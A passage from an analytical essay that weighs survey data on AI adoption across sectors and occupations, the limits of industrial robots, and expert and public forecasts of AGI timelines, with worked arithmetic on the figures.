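PatchCore is a specialist system built on a more general model, a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, which it uses to describe the patches. Its score may overstate how well it would work on a production line, where defects can be rare. If one product in 1,000 is defective and the system wrongly flags 1% of good ones, workers will have to check about ten false alarms for each real defect.

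Models that predict breakdowns similarly learn the normal pattern of a machine's vibration, temperature and power use, and alert engineers when the readings depart from it. A worn bearing, for example, may vibrate at an unusual frequency weeks before it fails. These models usually have few breakdowns to learn from, because factories replace parts early to avoid them. Each model is useful only for the kind of machine it has data on, so this part of manufacturing fits the specialist view well.

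### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was easier to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult than to make it see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Seeing and moving evolved long before abstract reasoning, so our brains do the difficult calculations involved without our noticing. Abstract reasoning feels hard to us because it is so much newer, even when it requires less calculation.

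In 2026, AI was still better at mathematics than at physical tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved research problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but weeks later it failed at most household tasks in RoboColosseum. Humans have had far longer to evolve physical skills than mathematical ones, but this doesn't explain why training has closed the gap with humans in mathematics and not in physical tasks.

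One possible explanation is a shortage of data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but few people had recorded the exact movements and forces of their hands. Arkhangelskiy's 13 hours of demonstrations covered only four kinds of object on one robot. Collecting 13 hours for each of 1,000 such jobs would take one person about six and a half years of full-time work. A large company could easily afford that, but the data would still cover only a tiny part of what people do with their hands.

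The experiments partly support this explanation. Varied data helped π0.7 with new tasks. The robot arms in RoboColosseum did well after 100 demonstrations per task, although those tasks also differed from the ones operators chose freely. But the humanoid also had 100 demonstrations per task and completed none of the tasks. Neuromeka's specialist beat π0.5 with the same factory data, even though π0.5 had far more pre-training. More data will probably help, but the robot's body and how engineers frame the task also matter.

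The cost of rare failures is a better explanation for the caution of factories. If a robot succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *r* seconds to put right, the average time lost per operation is

(1 − *p*) × *r*

Each of the two failures at Neuromeka took a worker about 47 seconds to repair. The last column shows what would happen if each failure instead stopped the line for ten minutes.

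| Success rate | Lost per operation, 47-second repair | Lost per operation, ten-minute stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 98% | 0.9 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 4.7 seconds | 60 seconds |

A small difference in success rates can therefore matter a great deal. Gasgoo reports that Xiaomi's 98% success rate is only one percentage point below the human rate, but at that rate the robot fails about twice as often as a person.

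Rare failures help explain why a factory might reject a general robot that works 90% of the time, and why such robots are likely to spread first in jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. They cannot explain the results in RoboColosseum, where most attempts failed. The robot also has to work unattended long enough to free someone for other work. At Neuromeka, the operator had to load or remove materials only every 12 to 15 minutes. If someone had needed to watch every cable go in, the robot would have saved almost no labor.

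## Where firms and workers use AI

Surveys of firms and workers, most of them American, suggest that manufacturers are not among the heaviest users of AI and do not use it mostly in production. We would expect the opposite if AI were mainly a tool for factories and laboratories. A manufacturer can use AI to guide a soldering robot, as Neuromeka did, but it can also use AI to write a brochure for the motors the robot helps to make.

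### The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses every two weeks about their revenue, staffing and prices, and since the autumn of 2023 it has also asked about AI. The bureau splits its sample of about 1.2 million employers into six panels that take turns, so each business receives the questions about once every 12 weeks for a year. The sample includes businesses of every size but excludes farms, railroads and the postal service, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026).

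Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write an advertisement should have answered no before, but should answer yes now. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research group, reports that the national rate was 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new. Under the old wording, the rate had taken about 20 months to rise from 4.6% to 10%, so the change in wording probably explains most of the seven-point jump.

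In the period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI.

For manufacturing, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, gives enough detail to calculate a rate. He reports that the share of manufacturers using AI rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, when the question widened. The rate under the old question was therefore

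7.5 / 1.59 ≈ 4.7%

and the rate under the new one, at the end of 2025, was about 12.2%. It had reached 13.9% by February 2026, according to Digit's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, a software company's summary of the Census data. Manufacturing is not at the bottom of the list, since the Economic Innovation Group (2026) finds the lowest rates in mining, construction, and accommodation and food services. But a manufacturer is only about a third as likely to use AI as a firm in the information sector.

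AI use is also far from universal. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56.2% of firms nationwide had no plans to use AI in the next six months. The most common reason they gave was that it was "not applicable" to their business.

### Office work inside manufacturing firms

The change of wording helps show what manufacturers use AI for, because firms that would answer no to the old question and yes to the new one use AI only outside production. Allen also puts the rise for professional services, a sector that includes lawyers, accountants and consultants, at 10.6 points, or 47%.

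| | Old question | New question | Share of AI users the old question missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 32% |
| All firms | 10% | 17.3% | 42% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 61% |

About six in ten manufacturers that now report using AI would probably have answered no to the old question, which covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The most likely explanation is that they use it for office work such as marketing, accounting and correspondence, which is not part of making their products. A consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing the service she sells, so the old question already counted much of the AI use in her sector.

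The 61% is a rough figure. Some manufacturers may have started using AI between the two versions of the survey, and others may have been unsure whether designing a product counts as producing goods. The rates for single sectors are also imprecise. If the true rates were 6% and 11%, the old question would have missed 45% of the manufacturers that use AI. The figure also doesn't measure how much firms use AI. Firms that use it in production may also use it in their offices.

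Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked firms directly about their use of AI in 15 business functions, and about 117,000 responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. AI use was least common in production, distribution and sourcing. These results combine all sectors, including firms with no production line, such as law firms, so they are weaker evidence about manufacturers than the effect of the wording.

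Of the firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. About 18% of all American firms used AI, and only about 9% used it in sales and marketing, the most common function. Where employees used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%).

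### Sectors and functions in Europe

In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analyzing written language, which 11.8% of businesses did. The figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency.

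In Eurostat's 2023 figures, as TechRound reports them, 29.4% of businesses in information and communication used AI, compared with 18.5% in professional, scientific and technical services and 3.2% in construction. These levels are out of date, but the sectors rank in a similar order in the more recent American data.

Eurostat also asks manufacturers what they use AI for. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, a commercial summary of the data, reports that 30.4% of those using AI apply it to marketing and sales and 27.1% to administration or management. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* finds that manufacturers used AI about as often in marketing and sales as in production in 2024. The two summaries differ on whether production or administration follows marketing. In 2023, 38.2% of manufacturers that used AI used it in production.

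Much of European manufacturers' use of AI is therefore in production, but they use it about as often for office work. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls AI use in EU manufacturing "modest and highly fragmented", based on published studies and interviews with companies and trade associations.

### Why surveys find 18% in one case and 78% in another

The Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI, while a survey of senior executives at about the same time put the figure at 78%. Central banks and researchers asked the same questions in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found an overall rate of 69%, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The most common use was generating text with large language models, at 41% of firms.

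One reason for the gap is that the Census Bureau's main rate counts every firm equally, while the American figure of 78% gives more weight to firms with more employees. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. Allen notes that in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but have 56.2% of employees.

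But weighting explains only part of the difference. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results by employment, which raised the rate from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The questions also differ. The American executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics, image processing and text generation, and the list may have reminded them of uses they had forgotten. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

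Rates from different surveys are therefore not comparable. The ranking of sectors within one survey is more informative, because the question and weighting are the same for every sector.

### Which workers use generative AI

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It covers only generative AI, and its respondents are individuals, not firms. Even so, sectors rank by AI use in nearly the same order as in the Census data.

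| Sector | Firms using AI, end of 2025 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

Allen found that, among five large sectors, workers' use of AI rose fastest in manufacturing, by 14.5 percentage points in the year to November 2025. That rise looks unusually large because it is measured from a low point. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the rate among manufacturing workers fell from 35.2% in August 2024 to 25.0% that November, then reached 41.2% in August 2025, only six points higher than a year earlier.

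Much of the dip was probably noise. Each survey includes about 3,500 workers, and if a tenth of them work in manufacturing, the margin of error for that group is about five points. The longer trend is still upward, and by May 2026 the rate was 47.7%, slightly above the 45% for all workers.

In a sector where about 12% of firms use AI, 40% of workers can be using it, because large firms employ so many of the workers and some employees use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. Manufacturing workers include accountants, engineers and sales managers, and some manufacturers are pharmaceutical companies. The sector's rate is therefore a poor guide to AI use on production lines, and the occupations of the people who use AI are a better one.

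*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from a federal database. They marked the tasks that were part of their job, then the ones generative AI regularly helped them do. A task's adoption rate is the share of people who do the task and use AI for it.

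| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 11.2% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |

Bick and colleagues describe generative AI use as "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations had a rate above 20%, which is strong evidence that generative AI has spread far beyond factories and laboratories. But only about one in six had a rate above 70%, and the highest rate for any task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

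An occupation can have a high rate without any task having one, because different people use AI for different tasks. Suppose a job consists of three tasks, and 40% of workers use AI for each. If their choices are independent, the share who use it for at least one task is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If the same people use AI for all three tasks, the share is only 40%. Real jobs fall in between, since Bick and colleagues find that some workers use AI for more tasks than others. Experienced users also apply it to more of their work, which suggests that people may use AI more widely as they learn.

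Generative AI use was lowest for physical and face-to-face work. None of the respondents who drove vehicles to work sites, collected specimens from patients or maintained medical equipment used it for those tasks. But a rate of zero can come from a small sample. Bick and colleagues included tasks with as few as 20 responses, and if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time.

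AI use is also low in some work that is not mainly physical. Receptionists had one of the lowest rates, although much of their work involves information, and no respondent used AI for the paperwork of recording service or repair work. Several researchers have scored occupations by how useful AI should be in them, based on its abilities and the content of the jobs. These scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers tend to use AI less than the scores predict, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technology skills may limit their use.

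### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies can see what people ask their chatbots, so they don't have to rely on people's memories as surveys do. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, so the companies' results disagreed with one another as well as with the survey.

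Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the studies sort conversations into tasks. The federal database describes tasks by purpose and activity, but the software that sorts chats usually has no information about the user's occupation. If a lawyer pastes in a contract paragraph and asks for clearer wording, she is drafting a legal document, but the software may record the task as editing. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists that task.

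Broad categories like this make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The ten most common tasks account for 46–61% of use in the chat logs but only 22% in the survey. Some economists have used chat logs to estimate which occupations AI affects most, but Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate.

Chat logs also count conversations instead of people. If one lawyer in a group of ten asks a chatbot 50 questions a week and the other nine never use it, a survey of the group would find that 10% use AI. The chat log would show 50 legal questions and nothing about the other nine lawyers. It could be used to study how much work goes through the chatbot, but not how many lawyers use one.

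The two methods agree better on basic activities than on detailed tasks. Earlier rounds of the survey and OpenAI's study of ChatGPT both found that writing was the most common use.

### Use without measurable gains

A firm counts as an AI user in the Census data whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or had one employee use AI to write a sales letter last week. Use at work is still fairly light. In November 2025, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average.

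According to the NBER's summary, 89% of executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. In an April 2026 talk, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Census Bureau economist Jarmin (2026) called the evidence of an effect on productivity "sparse and niche".

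This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organizations take time to adapt to a new technology, but we would also see it if the technology were not very useful. Adoption rates also don't show where AI creates the most value. One model that prevents breakdowns at a steelworks might be worth more than thousands of sales letters, so a supporter of the factory view could accept all these figures and still expect most of the economic gains to come from production.

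### Factory AI that surveys may miss

The surveys may also undercount AI in factories. Before the wording changed, the Census Bureau gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. A plant manager whose cameras have checked bottle caps for ten years may think of them as inspection equipment and report that the plant doesn't use AI. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that workers may similarly not notice AI built into other software.

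*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021. It used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, with questions designed to measure AI use. In the bureau's less detailed general business survey, only 1.8% of manufacturers reported using AI in September 2023.

Manufacturers did not abandon AI in those two years. One survey counts plants and the other counts firms, so a company with 20 plants can appear 20 times in the first and only once in the second. Only about 10% of businesses answered the general survey in the months when it included the additional AI questions, so those that did may also be unusual. But a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on how the bureau asks about AI. McElheran and colleagues add that use was far lower when they accounted for its intensity,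 so many of the plants that reported using AI used little of it.

Manufacturing may therefore lag behind finance and information by less than the general survey suggests. The evidence that AI has spread well beyond manufacturing is much stronger, because undercounting cameras in factories cannot explain the high use among lawyers, programmers and chief executives.

### Wide use and human-level ability

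Widespread use is better evidence of the breadth of AI systems than of how capable they are. Public relations specialists and network administrators both have adoption rates above 80%, and the survey listed ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples of generative AI. ChatGPT and Gemini are general models, so people in very different occupations are probably using the same few systems. However, the published rates by task don't identify the product, and some workers may be using specialist tools.

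People can also find an AI system useful when it is worse than they are at a task. A manager may save ten minutes by correcting a mediocre draft instead of writing one from scratch. Only 10.1% of American firms that use AI reported that it had replaced a task an employee used to do, according to the NC Department of Commerce. A firm may keep an employee on a task for legal reasons or because nobody has reorganized the work, so low replacement doesn't prove that AI can't do the task.

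## Expert forecasts and public expectations

Many Americans expect AI to become far more powerful than the chatbots they now use at work. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Most of them were probably imagining something more capable than a specialist industrial tool. But the result doesn't show when they expect this to happen, and people can also fear losing control of a specialist system, such as one that runs a power grid.

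When researchers ask for dates and amounts, the public expects less AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

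In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI would be in 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered the question in 2025, the average expectation was 8.06 for experts and 7.25 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public therefore put AI closer to credit cards than to electricity. A technology of that modest importance could still be widely used, since almost every kind of business accepts credit cards.

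These results don't show how many people expect AI to stay in factories and laboratories, because they don't measure what people think AI is for. They are easier to explain if people expect AI to change things slowly. Questions about whether AI will do good are even less useful here, because someone can be pessimistic either because they expect very capable AI or because they expect AI to disappoint. For example, Portfolio reports that in 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

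### What a median of 2050 means

The institute also asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

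The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% only in about 2057.

These figures are approximate because each combines two medians, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

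| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **47.5%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, which is lower than the 47.5% median of the panelists' own overall forecasts. With other answers, the product could be too high instead.

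The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what exists. Chen and his colleagues in San Diego already think AI has human-level intelligence, but many experts disagree, so a majority might take years to accept that a system meets the definition. Questions like this are also easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error in its report on an earlier question about what panelists would choose.

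### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098.

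The gap between the two dates goes back to the first survey. The figures for earlier surveys come from Portfolio; AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which lists the numbers of respondents; and the published papers on the first and third surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
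|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researchers who ran the 2023 survey acknowledging the puzzle, and asks whether respondents really expect people to build machines that are better at everything and then leave them unused for generations.

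AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. If respondents followed that instruction, a lack of adoption cannot be the explanation. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the occupation question as one about economic deployment, and some respondents may have read it the same way. Respondents may also have pictured something like translating a page when they read "task", but the work of a surgeon or a judge, with its trust and responsibility, when they read "occupation".

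Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which AI would have a given chance of reaching a milestone, and asked others for the chance that it would do so by a given year. The median researcher in the first group expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years, compared with 30% in the second group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that asking about fixed years consistently produces later forecasts.

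Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation answers from 2023 into a single forecast. It gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 50% date, because a single year hides how uncertain the researchers were and how much they disagreed. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Combining contradictory answers does not show which of them the researchers believed, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. He also found that the task date gets far more publicity than the occupation date, so people who know only the headline date of 2042 have seen the earlier of two conflicting results.

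### Earlier dates and easier definitions

Forecasts of AGI within a few years often use an easier definition. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The earlier milestone requires one system to pass a few tests, including typed conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. The later one requires a longer conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car. More than 1,800 people had contributed to each forecast. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

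The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI development, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself by doing AI research. The title does not include a probability, and an intelligence explosion is not the same as AGI. One stage in the project's model is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system could still be poor at other work.

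In a survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up about two-thirds of respondents.

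Yet 52.4% also said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample is in both groups, so some researchers must think the breakthrough is close or has already happened. The survey is small, so the 22.3% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and researchers who answer a news site's online questionnaire may not be typical.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much harder to meet. A system would fail if it beat the best professionals in every desk job except one, or if it cost more than five times as much as human labor. Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $340 a game, roughly 19 times what ARC Prize paid a person who solved one. Playing games is not an occupation, but the same ratio in accountancy would exceed the institute's limit.

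Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, which should be harder than the institute's milestone, but its date is eight years earlier. One reason may be that AI Impacts asked when the machines could exist, while the institute requires a product on sale that most of the panel accepts as AGI. The samples also differ. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while everyone AI Impacts invited had published on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that dates also vary by method, with prediction markets and compute-based models centered on the 2030s and surveys of researchers giving later dates.

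### Company leaders and skeptics

The heads of AI companies usually expect faster progress than either panel. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. He also said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Kahn (2026) also reports, in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, that OpenAI's Sam Altman has described AI as already starting to pass human level.

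Google DeepMind's leaders were more cautious at the time. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He listed missing capabilities, including learning from a few examples, continuous learning and better long-term memory. He differs from Altman partly in his definition of AGI, which requires every cognitive ability that people have, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard he calls "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder, Legg thinks agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028.

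All these people have money at stake. Their companies spend heavily on data centers, and investors are more willing to fund this spending if they expect AI to do most office work soon. But self-interest doesn't explain everything the leaders say. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI, according to Insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article (2026), although a slowdown could also suit a company that is already ahead. Company leaders also see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders do not, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously.

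LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Besides his theory that intelligence is always specialized, he argues that language models succeed because language is easy. At Davos, he said that they can pass a bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He thinks that planning requires a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that training on text alone will never produce one.

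He too has a financial interest. In November 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is developing world models from video, and investors who give up on language models might fund it instead. But he already held this view at Meta, where he says it made him unpopular, so he did not adopt it to attract investors.

The results of 2026 support part of his case. Robots failed most of the household tasks in RoboColosseum, including when language models controlled them. But Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan at all, because it is hard to save moves without predicting the result of each one. It also suggests that at least one gap on Hassabis's list, learning from a few examples, has narrowed.

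The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another longstanding skeptic, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable reasoners and need to work with explicit rules and symbols. He has built much of his public reputation on this criticism and would lose standing if it proved wrong, though he has no large AI laboratory to finance. AlphaProof, with its formal proof checker, fits his argument better than do the language models that outperformed it at the Olympiad a year later.

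### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 the most successful AI products were still expert systems. Simon had reason to be confident, because he and his colleagues had written programs that proved theorems in logic. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) reports that Simon and Allen Newell later proposed that the ability to manipulate symbols was enough for general intelligence. They wrongly assumed that a method that worked on logic would work on everything else.

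Others made the same mistake on a smaller scale. LeCun recalls that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky expected a computer to be the world's best chess player within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. Shadbolt describes how IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then tried to turn it into a physician but ended up with assistants for routine tasks.

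These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who extrapolates from one impressive result to all human work. But the number of failed predictions is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. Until it does, every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past must be wrong, and every forecast that it wouldn't must be right, whether AGI is two years away or impossible.

### Predictions that came too late

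Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote in spring 2022 that AGI was unlikely to emerge soon. He described AI systems as architectures that each achieve a single task, and expected them to keep filling niches as species do. One reason was that skills often fail to transfer between tasks that are not closely related. Another was that AI had little contact with the physical world, which he considered the largest obstacle to AGI.

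ChatGPT appeared that November. Shadbolt knew that developers could adapt GPT-3 to many tasks, but he treated it as a component of other services rather than the start of general systems. Four years later, a few general models write code, prove theorems and draft documents for people in most occupations, so his picture of AI as a collection of niche systems is out of date. Transfer was less of an obstacle when the training data covered most of what people write. His point about the physical world has held up better, although models without bodies have overtaken people at mathematics. His forecast has not yet failed under the definitions of general intelligence that require human-level ability at whole jobs.

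Researchers have made similar errors in surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat, respondents expected AI to take 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If even a few of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are as good as they appear, AI reached the first milestone about 19 years early. Whether it has reached the second depends on whether OpenAI's disputed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, also a Millennium Prize problem, is correct.

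The forecasts of the institute's panel became outdated even faster. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast, and the experts' was only about 10% higher.

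The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Eight hours is about two and a half times Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which was nearly seven times the 27 minutes METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The sevenfold rise is not exact because METR used a larger set of tasks for the newer model, but progress would have to slow sharply for 2030 to be right. The institute had already concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

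Researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task have also moved earlier in each new survey. People who fully account for the evidence should revise their forecasts in either direction about equally often, because they have already allowed for any progress they can foresee. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers have reacted too slowly, but there have been only three, and different people answered each time. Their forecasts of when AI will be able to do every occupation moved later by 48 years and then earlier by 66, which looks more like confusion about the question than a trend.

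Benchmark scores are also the part of AI progress most likely to exceed expectations, because developers train their models for tasks that a computer can score. An expert who underestimated progress on a programming benchmark may still be right about how long AI will take to do a whole job. Amodei's forecast for software developers is an early test. People at his own company still review the code that Claude writes, and few American firms that use AI say it has replaced any of their employees' tasks. Unless that changes very quickly, AI will not have replaced the work of all software developers by January 2027.
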